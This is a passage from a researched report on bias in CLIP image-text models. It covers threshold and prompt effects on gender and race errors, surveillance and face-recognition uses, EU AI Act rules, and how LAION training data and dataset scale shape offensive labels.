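The ordinary zero-shot classifier labels a picture "male" when s is above zero. On whole faces, three CLIP models were 92% to 96% accurate with this rule. On the eye region, they labelled nearly all the men correctly but labelled between 45% and 66% of the women male, depending on the model. The researchers then moved the threshold from zero to the value that gave the highest average of the two genders' accuracies on separate training pictures. The table shows the percentage of eye-region pictures labelled correctly before and after this change.

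| CLIP model | Men, boundary at zero | Women, boundary at zero | Men, moved boundary | Women, moved boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 97.7 | 49.8 | 81.6 | 77.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 98.8 | 54.9 | 82.5 | 87.6 |
| ResNet-50 (enlarged) | 99.0 | 33.9 | 75.9 | 76.7 |

At these rates, the number of women ViT-L/14 labeled as men fell from about 2,700 to about 740, while the number of men it labeled as women rose from about 60 to about 940. Total errors fell by about 1,100, and slightly more than half of the remaining errors were now misclassified men. Only the cut-off changed, with no training of CLIP and no new text.

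Much of the original error thus came from a constant shift towards the male wording in the scores for pictures of eyes. This put many women on the male side of zero, and subtracting a fixed amount from the male score corrected much of the error. Low resolution was not the main cause, since CLIP still recognised women better from whole-face pictures shrunk to a quarter of their size than from full-size eye pictures. A linear classifier trained on the same image embeddings did hardly better than the moved boundary. For the best model, overall accuracy was 86.2% with the linear classifier and 85.3% with the moved boundary. The remaining errors come from eye pictures of men and women whose scores overlap, so no cut-off can separate them.

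Finding the right boundary takes labelled pictures, which zero-shot classification is supposed to make unnecessary. The method also balances errors only between the two groups the developer measures. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues did not break down their results by race, and a boundary that equalises the errors of men and women overall could still leave Black women with more errors than White women. Setting a separate boundary for each racial group would require the system to know, or guess, each person's race.

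A threshold also may not block labels that should not be applied to anyone on the basis of a photograph, such as "criminal". A minimum score can keep a dog classifier from labelling a teapot, because the teapot matches every label poorly, but a face can match "criminal" quite well. Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, studied this problem in SteerViT, a different kind of model that highlights the part of a picture matching a phrase. Like a zero-shot classifier, SteerViT applies a softmax and has to choose some region of the picture. The researchers showed it synthetic pictures of four people who were identical except for perceived race. The model selected the Black person 33 percentage points more often when given "the suspicious person" than when given the neutral phrase "the person".

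SteerViT isn't CLIP, so these numbers don't carry over, and a model forced to choose doesn't necessarily select Black people. Four other models that find objects from text, including CLIPSeg, which is built on CLIP, showed no such effect for crime words. But the attempted remedies are relevant to CLIP. Low confidence was a usable sign that an object was missing from the picture and a much poorer sign that a request called for a stereotype. Azizi and colleagues therefore trained the model to abstain. Its scores then separated sensitive and absent words from legitimate requests almost perfectly, even for words it had not seen in training. But with the threshold at 0.5, it refused 99.8% of the sensitive words from its training and only 62% of the new ones, because that threshold was wrong for unfamiliar words.

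### The wording of a label

The wording of the labels can change a classifier's errors even when the classes stay the same. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues tried ten wordings for each task, such as "a photograph of a male eye" and "a detailed image of the eye of a male person", each with its female counterpart. Before they moved the boundary, accuracy on the eye region was above 95% for men with most wordings, but often below 60% for women, and below 30% with some wordings for the ResNet model. No wording was best for both genders and all three models. Averaging the text embeddings of all ten gave steadier results, usually somewhere in the middle, so it avoids the results of the worst wording but does not correct the bias towards "male".

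CLIP's text encoder is highly sensitive to wording in general. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) took 190 queries from a video-search competition and ranked about a million video stills by their similarity to each. They then altered the queries, keeping the same search targets, and compared the rankings. Replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing left very little overlap among the top results. Even adding a full stop changed the results somewhat. Shuffling the words often changed the rankings less than cutting the query down to its nouns, which suggests that the encoder depends more on which words are present than on their order.

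The study mostly tested OpenCLIP models trained on LAION data, using queries that described places, objects and actions, so it doesn't show that a synonym affects one racial group more than another. But it makes such an effect plausible, because a zero-shot classifier can change its answer when a similarity changes by less than 0.01, and replacing a label with a synonym changes its similarity to different pictures by different amounts.

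Putting a label into a sentence does not reliably restrict its meaning either. *CLIP2StyleGAN* (2021), a paper on editing generated faces, compared portraits with a large vocabulary of possible labels. Words unrelated to hair still scored highly in the template "A picture of a man with {} hair", and for some portraits "machine-learning" scored higher than "male". The paper concluded that zero-shot CLIP would be unusable on portraits unless the labels were strongly filtered. Averaging each label over several templates helped only a little.

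Adding demographic details to the wording can help some groups more than others. *D3G* (2025) added details such as race or age to CLIP's prompts and combined them with generated pictures of people from different groups. Including race, in seven categories, raised accuracy most for East Asian people, while age was the most useful detail for Indian people. For White people, the race prompts were the worst of those tried, even though White people were the largest group in the dataset. This fits the earlier evidence that CLIP matches White faces poorly to the word "White". But the method changed the pictures as well as the words, so the differences can't be attributed to wording alone. *D3G* suggests that CLIP saw too few good examples of some groups, but this is still a guess because OpenAI has not released the training data.

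### Descriptions written by language models

A developer can also have a language model describe each class and then compare the picture with the descriptions. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, introduced one form of this method. They asked GPT-3 which visual features distinguish each category in a photograph and turned every feature into a text such as "a hen, which has a beak". The score of a class is the average of CLIP's scores for its features:

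s(c, x) = [φ(d₁, x) + φ(d₂, x) + … + φ(dₖ, x)] / k

where x is the image, d₁ to dₖ are the descriptions of class c, and φ is CLIP's score for how well a description fits the image. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by about three to five percentage points, depending on the CLIP model. A developer can also read the descriptions to see what contributed to an answer.

The method adds a second source of bias, GPT-3's descriptions. For "wedding", they mostly specified a groom in a tuxedo. CLIP already favoured Western weddings when given only the word "wedding", and the descriptions did not correct this.

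When a classifier averages scores across several descriptions of a class, one description can exclude a group. For example, a photograph of a West African wedding might score 0.27 and 0.26 on two general descriptions and 0.20 on "a groom wearing a tuxedo". The average is 0.243, so the classifier chooses a rival class that scores 0.250. If the developer replaces the tuxedo with a dashiki, a West African garment, and this description scores 0.26, the average rises to 0.263 and the classifier chooses "wedding".

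Menon and Vondrick made edits of this kind by writing several sets of wedding descriptions with different clothing, including dashikis and kimonos. They labeled an image "wedding" if any one set scored higher than the other classes. Accuracy on weddings from other cultures rose substantially, but someone first had to notice the problem and know what people wear at the weddings the classifier was missing. Each additional set also makes it easier for any image to be labeled "wedding", so a developer would need to check whether the classifier now mislabels more festivals and parties as weddings.

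Later work has improved the descriptions, but the usual measures reveal little about how errors affect different groups of people. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) compares language-model prompts with six other methods on five datasets. It reports accuracy and the severity of mistakes, measured by how far the wrong class is from the right one in a hierarchy of categories. By this measure, calling a terrier a lorry is a worse mistake than calling it a spaniel. Such a hierarchy doesn't account for the history that makes "gorilla" a worse label for a Black person than "lorry", and the comparison doesn't separate the results by race or gender. A developer who adopts generated descriptions for their better average accuracy would still have to test whether they move errors from one group to another.

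## Surveillance, identification and other misuse risks

OpenAI's researchers also worried about the labels that people would choose on purpose. In their example, a developer uses CLIP to pick out shoplifters in pictures from a department store. The developer only has to type the label, whereas an older kind of classifier would have needed many pictures of known shoplifters. Anyone collecting those pictures would soon have noticed that most look like pictures of shoppers.

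A photograph can show a man putting a scarf in his bag, but not whether he means to pay for it. If the only labels are "shopper" and "shoplifter", CLIP will still assign one of them to every customer. Even a classifier that detected theft fairly well would mostly flag honest people, since few customers steal. Suppose 10 of a shop's 2,000 daily visitors are thieves, and the classifier flags 80% of the thieves and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 8 thieves and about 100 honest customers. The false accusations may also fall more heavily on some groups than on others, as CLIP's crime-related labels did on FairFace.

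Many of the abilities that make CLIP useful also help with surveillance. A model that reads text in pictures can make scanned documents searchable or support a blind person's screen reader, but it can also read licence plates. CLIP's developers say that recognising actions, guessing where a photograph was taken and reading emotions from faces likewise have both kinds of use. They tested CLIP on two surveillance tasks: describing camera footage and naming people.

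### Tests on security-camera footage

For the first task, OpenAI tested CLIP on 515 low-resolution images from 12 video sequences of real outdoor scenes. CLIP had to pick the right caption for each image from at least six written by the researchers, and it did so for 91.8% of the images.

They then made the test harder by adding at least one caption that was nearly right, such as "parking lot with red car" for a car park with a white car. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose a nearly right caption 40.7% of the time. Other wrong captions made up 8.2% of the answers in both versions, so the whole drop in accuracy came from CLIP confusing the true caption with a nearly right one. When CLIP chose either of these, it was right about 56% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

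When researchers asked CLIP to choose between two descriptions of a small detail in a picture, such as whether or not a person was standing in the corner, its results were close to chance.

In 2021, CLIP could tell a car park from a school campus, but a camera's owner already knows where the camera is. It was poor at detecting what a guard might want to know, such as the colour of a car or whether anyone was there. The 515 images in the sample were also less varied than 515 unrelated images would be, because images from the same sequence usually show much the same scene.

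### Naming celebrities

OpenAI tested whether CLIP could name people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For each of about 8,000 pictures, the model chose a name from a list, with no training beyond the captions it had already learned from. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four versions of CLIP. The three ResNet models differ in size and use an older type of image encoder.

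| CLIP model | 100 names | 1,000 names | 2,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 59.2 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| ResNet-50, 64 times the computation | 56.4 | 39.5 | 38.4 |
| ResNet-50, 16 times the computation | 52.7 | 37.4 | 36.3 |
| ResNet-50, 4 times the computation | 52.8 | 38.1 | 37.3 |

Random guessing would be right 1% of the time with 100 names and 0.1% with 1,000. Going from 1,000 names to 2,000 lowered the best model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, which suggests that it could identify some of the faces reliably and the others hardly at all. Commercial services built for the task, such as Google's Celebrity Recognition, did better. CelebA contains mostly lighter-skinned people, and OpenAI could not control for race, gender or age, so the test doesn't show whether CLIP identifies people in some groups more reliably than in others.

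Agarwal and colleagues predicted that more powerful models would need fewer pictures of a person to connect the face with a name. They cited the CelebA results, but these are weak evidence because the test varied the size of the model, not the number of pictures per person, and the smallest ResNet did slightly better than the next larger one.

OpenAI did not expect CLIP to change surveillance much where good tools already existed. Face recognition had large datasets and specialised systems, and other models were better at finding and outlining objects in a picture. It expected CLIP to matter more for niche uses that had no dataset, because CLIP removed the need for training data and lowered the skill required.

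### How many pictures it takes to learn a face

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (*Does CLIP Know My Face?*, 2022) tested the prediction more directly by counting or controlling how often each person appeared in the training data. They measured how often a CLIP model picked the right name out of 1,000 for a person's photographs. They pooled the answers for up to 30 photographs of each person, which makes a high score easier to get than in OpenAI's test, where each photograph counted separately.

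Some of the models were OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M. The researchers trained the others on Conceptual Captions, which has 2.8 million image-text pairs. They added a fixed number of captioned pictures of each of 100 celebrities to this dataset and left out another 100 celebrities as a control group.

| Training data | Pictures of the person in it | People recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million pairs | 1 | 24.9% |
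| 2.8 million pairs | 10 | about two thirds |
| 2.8 million pairs | 75 | over 95% |
| 400 million pairs | 25 to 50 | about 60% |
| 400 million pairs | under 300 | over 69% |

False matches were rare. The models trained on the smaller collection matched fewer than 1.8% of the control group to their names. The LAION models made no false matches, but their control group had only eight people, so the true rate could still be as high as about 30%. The group was small because the researchers could hardly find a public figure missing from the dataset, which included all 507 celebrities they first looked up and 10 of 18 European actors chosen as less likely to appear.

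The prediction about more powerful models holds only in part. On LAION-400M, the largest model, ViT-L/14, recognised 11.75% more people than ViT-B/32 trained on the same pictures. On the smaller collection, size made no noticeable difference. The models trained on that collection reached only 14% to 21% accuracy on ImageNet, yet they learned most of the names from ten pictures per person. A model evidently doesn't have to be good at recognising objects in general to match a face to a name. A person's share of the training data also seems to matter, since ten pictures among 2.8 million worked about as well as several dozen among 400 million.

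It is less certain whether CLIP can name private individuals. Hintersdorf and colleagues tested only public figures, to avoid violating anyone's privacy. The model trained on one image of each celebrity came closest to an ordinary person's situation, and it still recognised about a quarter of them. However, the captions in Conceptual Captions had words such as "actor" in place of names, so the added celebrities were almost the only named people in the data, which may have made their names easier to learn. A private person with a single captioned photograph among hundreds of millions is a harder case.

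Both tests also gave the model a list that contained the right name. CLIP can only choose from the names it is given, so it will give a stranger who isn't on the list someone else's name. A wrong name is worse than a wrong object label if a guard or a police officer acts on it.

Hintersdorf and colleagues thought such tests could be useful as well as dangerous. CLIP's training data is unpublished, so people can't look themselves up in it, but if a model recognised them, they would have evidence that a company had used their pictures. A negative result would be much weaker evidence that their pictures had not been used, because the LAION models failed to recognise up to about three in ten of the people they had been trained on.

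Later research has extended the question to image generators. *NAMESAKES* (2026) distinguishes reproducing a particular training picture from learning a coherent identity, where a generator connects a name with one recognisable face. A model could therefore pass a test for copied pictures and still have learned what someone looks like.

### Inferring things about strangers

A model can reveal sensitive facts about people who were not in its training data. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) separates memorisation, in which a model reproduces information from its training data, from inference, in which it derives information from indirect cues. The paper summarises earlier research in which models that take both images and text inferred people's demographics, location, socioeconomic status and lifestyle from pictures that looked harmless.

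CLIP's image embeddings contain information about race, as the linear probe's high accuracy on FairFace's race labels showed. Faces have no comparable visible signs of religion or political opinion. A zero-shot classifier will still assign a label for these traits, but the label may reflect little more than a stereotype about who looks religious or conservative.

Chat models that accept images can go further, because they can combine clues. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 vision-language models on 36 privacy-related attributes, with material in Chinese and English, and found that reasoning contributed more to the risk than perception. For example, a model might read a school's name on a jumper in one picture and a street sign in another, and connect the two. CLIP can supply the perception in such a system, but it can't connect the clues. The greater danger to private individuals in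 2026 may therefore come from models that piece together a profile, since they can do this even if the person's face was not in the training data.

### The model card and the licence

A model card is a document in which developers describe what a model is for and how they tested it. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP names AI researchers as the intended users and puts every deployed use, commercial or not, out of scope. It advises against even image search in a constrained setting without thorough testing on a specific, fixed set of labels, because CLIP's performance varies so much with the labels. Surveillance and face recognition are "always out-of-scope regardless of performance", because there were no established norms for testing such systems and checking that people used them fairly.

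Ecosyste.ms' *CLIP*, a catalogue entry for OpenAI's code repository, lists the licence as MIT, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. A developer can therefore ignore the restrictions in the model card without breaking the licence, and can download a trained model with a single function call in OpenAI's *CLIP* repository.

The ViT-L/14 version alone had about 6.4 million downloads in one month of 2026, according to its Hugging Face page. Automated systems may download the same model repeatedly, so this figure doesn't show how many people use it. Still, it seems unlikely that nearly all of the downloads come from researchers studying how CLIP behaves.

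### CLIP in security cameras

The best-documented deployment is in surveillance, which OpenAI's model card for CLIP rules out. In 2024 Verkada, an American maker of security cameras, introduced a tool that lets customers search for people and vehicles by describing them in their own words. According to Verkada's white paper, the tool uses an OpenCLIP model trained on more than 2 billion image-text pairs. OpenAI's card does not formally cover that model, but its reasons for ruling out surveillance apply equally to it.

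Verkada's cameras crop images of people and vehicles, and the system compares the embeddings of those images with that of the customer's query. Verkada's *Scaling Natural-Language Video Search* reports more than 31,000 customer organisations, 800 million new embeddings a day and thousands of searches a day. Each search may well be the kind of niche use OpenAI had expected, but a single product now offers all of these uses to tens of thousands of customers. Verkada had already built separate models for face search and licence plates, which fits OpenAI's view that CLIP would add little to those tasks.

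When Verkada announced the tool, it listed "retailers looking to identify shoplifters" among the possible users, three years after OpenAI used shoplifters as its example of a worrying category. The suggested queries are more careful. They describe visible things, such as "person holding red vase near front door", so a human, rather than the model, has to decide whether anyone stole the vase. The results will also include customers who bought a vase.

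Verkada chose to miss as few true matches as possible and accept more false ones, because it reasoned that users can filter them out. That is sensible when searching for a lost delivery van, but when the query describes a suspect, a guard may look more closely at each person matched by mistake.

Verkada's tool accepts almost any text, rather than the fixed list in OpenAI's advice, so the company relies on blocking certain queries. It rejects queries about race, ethnicity, nationality or religious beliefs, as well as names of specific people and slurs that compare people to animals. Its published list doesn't mention political affiliation or words for crime, though a ban on "inferred content" might cover some of these. In the company's own tests, its moderation model caught 79% of inappropriate queries, while GPT-4 caught 67%. Verkada also uses a list of banned words and a moderation service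 from OpenAI, so the full system may catch more. None of these checks can correct the results of a permitted query if they rank one group of people higher than another.

404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* describes at least hundreds of police searches for people on the camera network of Flock, another American company. Officers typed descriptions such as "person on skateboard", and some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. The article doesn't identify the model behind the search, so it is evidence of demand for free-text searches but not of CLIP's errors.

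Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that cost used to limit this kind of surveillance. Nobody wants to pay officers to stare at places where almost nothing happens, or to write down what every passer-by is wearing and carrying. Software can do both and keep the results in a searchable database.

### European law on biometric categorisation

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) bans some of the classifiers that people can build by giving CLIP a list of labels. Article 5 prohibits systems that sort individual people by using their biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Recital 30, part of the Act's preamble, gives a person's face and fingerprints as examples of biometric data and exempts the lawful sorting of biometric datasets, for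 instance by hair or eye colour.

CLIP has no fixed categories, so responsibility under this ban probably falls mainly on whoever supplies the labels and deploys the system. A shop that sorted its customers' faces by FairFace's seven racial labels would very likely violate the ban. The ban does not depend on accuracy, so a classifier that guesses political opinions from faces is not exempt just because its guesses are inaccurate.

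The ban does not mention gender, age or health. Under Annex III, systems that categorise people by other "sensitive or protected attributes" are high-risk, meaning legal but subject to additional requirements. Recital 54 links these attributes to the list of sensitive data in the EU's data protection law, which includes health but not gender or age. A system that guessed illnesses from faces would therefore probably be high-risk, but it is less clear whether a gender classifier would be. Recital 16 makes an exception for minor features of a larger service, such as face filters on social networks.

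Other parts of Article 5 concern labels from the earlier tests. According to Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Act bans systems that assess someone's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, but exempts systems that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts about criminal activity. Labelling strangers "criminal" from their faces comes close to this ban. A guard who searches for a person with a red vase after a vase has gone missing is at least starting from a fact. Using labels such as "happy", "angry" and "bored" to infer emotions in a classroom or workplace would be illegal, except for medical or safety reasons.

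These rules do not clearly cover free-text camera search. A slogan on a T-shirt is not obviously biometric data, so a search for people wearing one might fall outside the ban on categorisation even though it reveals their political opinions. The searches that 404 Media reported took place in the United States, where the Act does not govern the police.

Breaking the bans can cost a company up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls supervision and enforcement "highly fragmented and decentralized". An amendment of July 2026 also deferred the rules for high-risk systems, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

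The same amendment makes it easier to test for bias. To check whether a classifier gives insulting labels to Black people more often than to White people, a developer needs pictures of people whose race is known, and European law restricts the use of such data. The original Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using sensitive data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends that basis to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, where the data are strictly necessary and the same safeguards apply.

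## How training data and dataset size shape the bias

OpenAI has not published the captions CLIP was trained on, so most of the evidence about the source of the bias comes from OpenCLIP models trained on LAION's public datasets. Researchers can count who appears with which words in these datasets and compare models trained on different ones.

### How captions turn into closeness

In each training step, CLIP compares an image with every caption in the batch. Let t₁ be the embedding of the image's own caption, t₂ to tₙ the embeddings of the other captions, and p₁ to pₙ the probabilities that the model currently gives them. Apart from its size, the step moves the image's embedding in the direction

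t₁ − (p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + … + pₙtₙ)

The image moves towards its own caption and away from incorrect captions to which the model assigns high probability. When p₁ is already close to 1, the image hardly moves.

The same encoder processes every picture, so a step that brings one man's police photograph closer to "criminal" also brings similar photographs of other men a little closer. A picture of a woman with the same word in its caption pulls the other way. Over billions of examples the pulls partly cancel, and the imbalance between them remains. If the encoders were flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss on large batches, the result would be

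100 × cos(image, caption) = log [P(image, caption) / (P(image) × P(caption))] + constant

The fraction is how often an image and a caption occur together, divided by how often they would by chance. If pictures of a group appear with a word twice as often as they would by chance, their similarity to the word rises by log 2 / 100, or about 0.007, which doubles the word's odds in a zero-shot classifier.

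A uniform helps CLIP match a picture to "nurse", and so does a woman's face if most of the nurses in the captioned pictures are women. CLIP's encoders have to represent hundreds of millions of captions with embeddings of only several hundred numbers each, so they give similar pictures similar associations, including pictures of people whose captions never contained "nurse".

### Who appears with which words in LAION-400M

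Researchers need to know who is in the pictures to count pairings, but LAION's captions often don't include this, so Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people automatically. They worked with about 376 million of LAION-400M's image-caption pairs, because the dataset lists only web addresses for the pictures and some were no longer online.

An object detector drew about 277 million boxes around people. One annotator checked 200 pictures and found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. In 10% the detector had boxed something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone. The researchers discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million pictures.

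For gender, three language models that accept images labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers kept 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used them to fine-tune a SigLIP classifier. The classifier then labelled the rest. It matched 97.2% of the labels held back for testing and reached 95% and 90% accuracy on two other datasets. For race, the researchers sampled 7 million pictures whose captions contained words, such as country names, linked to one of seven groups, and repeated the procedure. This classifier matched 87.4% of the held-back labels. Its average agreement with the two human annotators was 0.638 on Cohen's kappa, almost as high as their agreement with each other.

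The classifiers therefore assign roughly the same labels a stranger would, but they may use more than the person's appearance. Girrbach and colleagues found that the gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. If the race classifier labelled some people Middle Eastern partly because they carried rifles or stood in a war zone, the counts would exaggerate the link between Middle Eastern people and violent captions.

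Men appeared in 42% of the boxes and women in 35%. Race was unclear in more than half of the boxes. White people appeared in about 28%, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. The researchers then collected every picture whose caption contained any of 63 words related to crime, and compared each group's share of these pictures with its share of the whole dataset.

| Group | Share among crime-word captions, relative to the whole dataset |
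|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The tone of the captions followed a similar pattern. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The negative share was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40%, of any racial group.

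When a caption contains a crime word, the person pictured may be a victim, a judge or an actor rather than someone who committed a crime. The caption also describes the whole picture, so if a detective and a suspect appear together, CLIP learns to connect the word with both.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how these imbalances could affect the model. Black people's share rises to 1.51 times its usual level and White people's falls to 0.78 times, a ratio of 1.9. In an ideally fitted model, this would put crime words about 0.007 closer to pictures of Black people than to pictures of White people. For Middle Eastern and White people, the ratio is 3.9 and the gap would be 0.014.

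OpenAI's face test only partly matches these counts. Men did receive more crime-related labels than women, and East Asian faces received the fewest of any racial group. But White faces received the most, even though LAION's captions link White people to crime less often than expected by chance. OpenAI's captions may differ from LAION's, and the poor fit of the "White" label may have affected the results more than the association with crime did.

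### How well the counts predict gender bias

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether imbalances in the captions predict those in the model. They took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that each appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they selected the pictures that showed only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women. They then calculated the word's association score for women against men in a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, and fitted a straight line to predict the score from the share.

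The quality of the fit is measured by R², which is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors around the line) / (sum of squared distances from the average score)

R² measures how well the line predicts the words' scores, from 0 (no better than giving every word the average score) to 1 (every word lies on the line). It was 0.71 when the photographs in the association test came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other collections. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models but was weaker for a second list of words, which included more adjectives and other terms that often appear in captions without people.

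The image generator Stable Diffusion gave similar results. The researchers used versions 1.1 and 1.4 to generate up to 100 usable pictures for each word and counted the women. R² was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4, even though both were trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B rather than on LAION-400M.

Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results as a linear fit predicting 60–70% of the gender bias. This figure is R², which shows how well the captions predict which words lean more towards women than others. It doesn't show how much of the bias would disappear if someone corrected the captions, whether the model amplifies the imbalance, or whether it leans towards men across the board. For example, if women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of the pictures for three jobs, an image generator that draws women at those same rates has an R² of exactly 1. So does one that draws them 5%,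 50% and 95% of the time, exaggerating every imbalance by half, and one that draws them 0%, 30% and 60% of the time, too rarely for every job. All three score 1 because each set of results lies on a straight line.

The unexplained 30–40% may also come from the data. If "surgeon" often appears near "golf" in captions, and "golf" often appears with men, CLIP could indirectly connect surgeons with men in a way that the count for "surgeon" doesn't capture. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three percentage points.

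The same test for race was inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who weren't White. Captions in LAION-400M disproportionately pair crime words with Black and Middle Eastern people, but we can't use the fit for gender to estimate how much of that imbalance CLIP inherits.

### Training on rebalanced data

Retraining on changed data is a better test of cause and effect. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models on original and rebalanced versions of WebLI, Google's collection of web pictures and captions.

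The study measured two biases. Representation bias is a preference for one group when the picture contains no evidence either way, such as "man" scoring higher than "woman" on pictures of objects. Association bias is the difference in how readily the model applies an occupation label to men and to women.

Their algorithm gives each image-text pair a weight q between 0 and 1. Let s be 1 if the pair involves a woman and 0 if not, let y be 1 if it involves a given occupation, and let π be the desired share of women. The algorithm looks for weights that bring two averages close to zero:

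average of q × (s − π) ≈ 0

average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0

The first condition balances the dataset as a whole, and the second balances each occupation. If the target is one half, a dataset with 80 male and 20 female pilots could meet the second condition by keeping only a quarter of the male pilots. The researchers sampled pairs according to the weights and kept about 90% of the data.

Another version of the data also removed the correlation between gender and related things, such as computers and briefcases. Balancing gender only in images of pilots may not be enough, because a cockpit looks like a machine and the captions of other images may associate machines with men.

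On the original data, training on more examples did not reduce the preference for "man", and it increased the occupation gap. Rebalancing reduced both. Also removing the related correlations reduced the preference for "man" further, especially in models with large embeddings and long training, but it left a larger occupation gap than rebalancing alone. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think this happened because the algorithm couldn't satisfy all the conditions at once.

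The preference for "man" depended mostly on the data used last in training, even when that data made up only a tenth of the total. The occupation gap depended instead on how much of the training used balanced data, whether that came first or last. A developer can correct the preference for "man" by briefly fine-tuning a finished model, but needs balanced data from the start to reduce the occupation gap as much as rebalancing allows.

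In a larger experiment, the researchers trained SigLIP models on 10 billion examples from a higher-quality part of WebLI. They gave each model one picture of a man and one of a woman and had it choose which person had a given occupation. The table shows the largest gap for any occupation, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman. MIAP is a collection of more varied photographs than the two sets of faces.

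| Test pictures | Original data | Rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

This model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly with rebalancing, from 77.0% to 77.5%. In the smaller experiments, rebalancing improved classification but made the models worse at matching pictures with captions, because it removed some of the examples that showed people.

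Changing the training data reduced the bias in the experiment, so the data cause part of it. However, the largest gap shrank by only 12% to 28%. The algorithm can balance only the genders and occupations that software detects in the pairs, and it leaves many indirect associations in place. The experiments covered gender and occupations but not race or crime.

### From 400 million pairs to 2 billion

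A larger dataset might dilute the most biased captions or add more like them. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared ViT-L/14 models trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B, which has 2.3 billion English pairs. In its test with "human being" and seven offensive labels, the LAION-400M model labelled 18.6% of the Chicago portraits "human being", compared with 9.4% for the LAION-2B model and 13.4% for OpenAI's own model. The share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 14.0% (13 of 93) with the LAION-400M model to 77.4% (72 of 93) with the LAION-2B model.

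A follow-up, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), ran the same test on 14 models and showed that this increase doesn't hold for smaller ones. The table shows the percentage of each group that models labelled "criminal" when trained on LAION-400M and, after the arrow, on LAION-2B. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have roughly a third as many parameters as ViT-L/14.

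| Group | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99 → 80 | 89 → 49 | 12 → 77 |
| Latino men | 98 → 51 | 84 → 38 | 2 → 71 |
| White men | 89 → 33 | 63 → 27 | 8 → 61 |
| Asian men | 89 → 10 | 42 → 10 | 0 → 29 |
| Black women | 81 → 8 | 44 → 33 | 21 → 41 |
| Latina women | 16 → 1 | 21 → 14 | 4 → 39 |
| White women | 9 → 1 | 13 → 21 | 2 → 23 |
| Asian women | 11 → 0 | 7 → 2 | 0 → 7 |

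The large model's starting figure for Black men is 12% in the follow-up and 14% in the earlier paper, probably because the follow-up averaged two versions of the model saved at slightly different points in training.

With more data, the small models used "criminal" less for every group except White women in ViT-B/16, while the large model used it more for every group. Trained on LAION-2B, the large model labelled about as many Black men "criminal" as ViT-B/32 did. Its rate on LAION-400M was unusually low because it labelled most Black men "suspicious person" instead. Birhane and colleagues' breakdown shows that as "criminal" rose by 63 percentage points for Black men, "suspicious person" fell by 65 and "human being" rose by 1. The large model already gave nearly all of these men an offensive label when trained on the smaller dataset. "Criminal" is arguably the worse label, but its rise from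 14% to 77% doesn't mean that five times as many Black men received an offensive one.

The overall fall in the "human being" label occurred mainly among images of women. In the large model, the label fell by 56 points for White women, 41 for Latina women and 15 for Black women, but rose by 50 for Asian men. In ViT-B/16, by contrast, the larger dataset clearly improved results for Black men, raising "human being" by 31 points and lowering "criminal" by 31.

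Other things changed along with the size of the dataset. LAION's makers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs whose picture and caption matched poorly, and they lowered the required similarity from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger collection. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* ran hate-detection software on samples of the captions and found that the share it flagged rose from 0.298% to 0.344%. The paper reports an increase of about 12%, a cautious figure that allows for sampling error. The rise amounts to less than one extra flagged caption in 2,000. Since the small models learned from the same captions, hateful captions alone can't explain why "criminal" became more common in one model and less common in the others.

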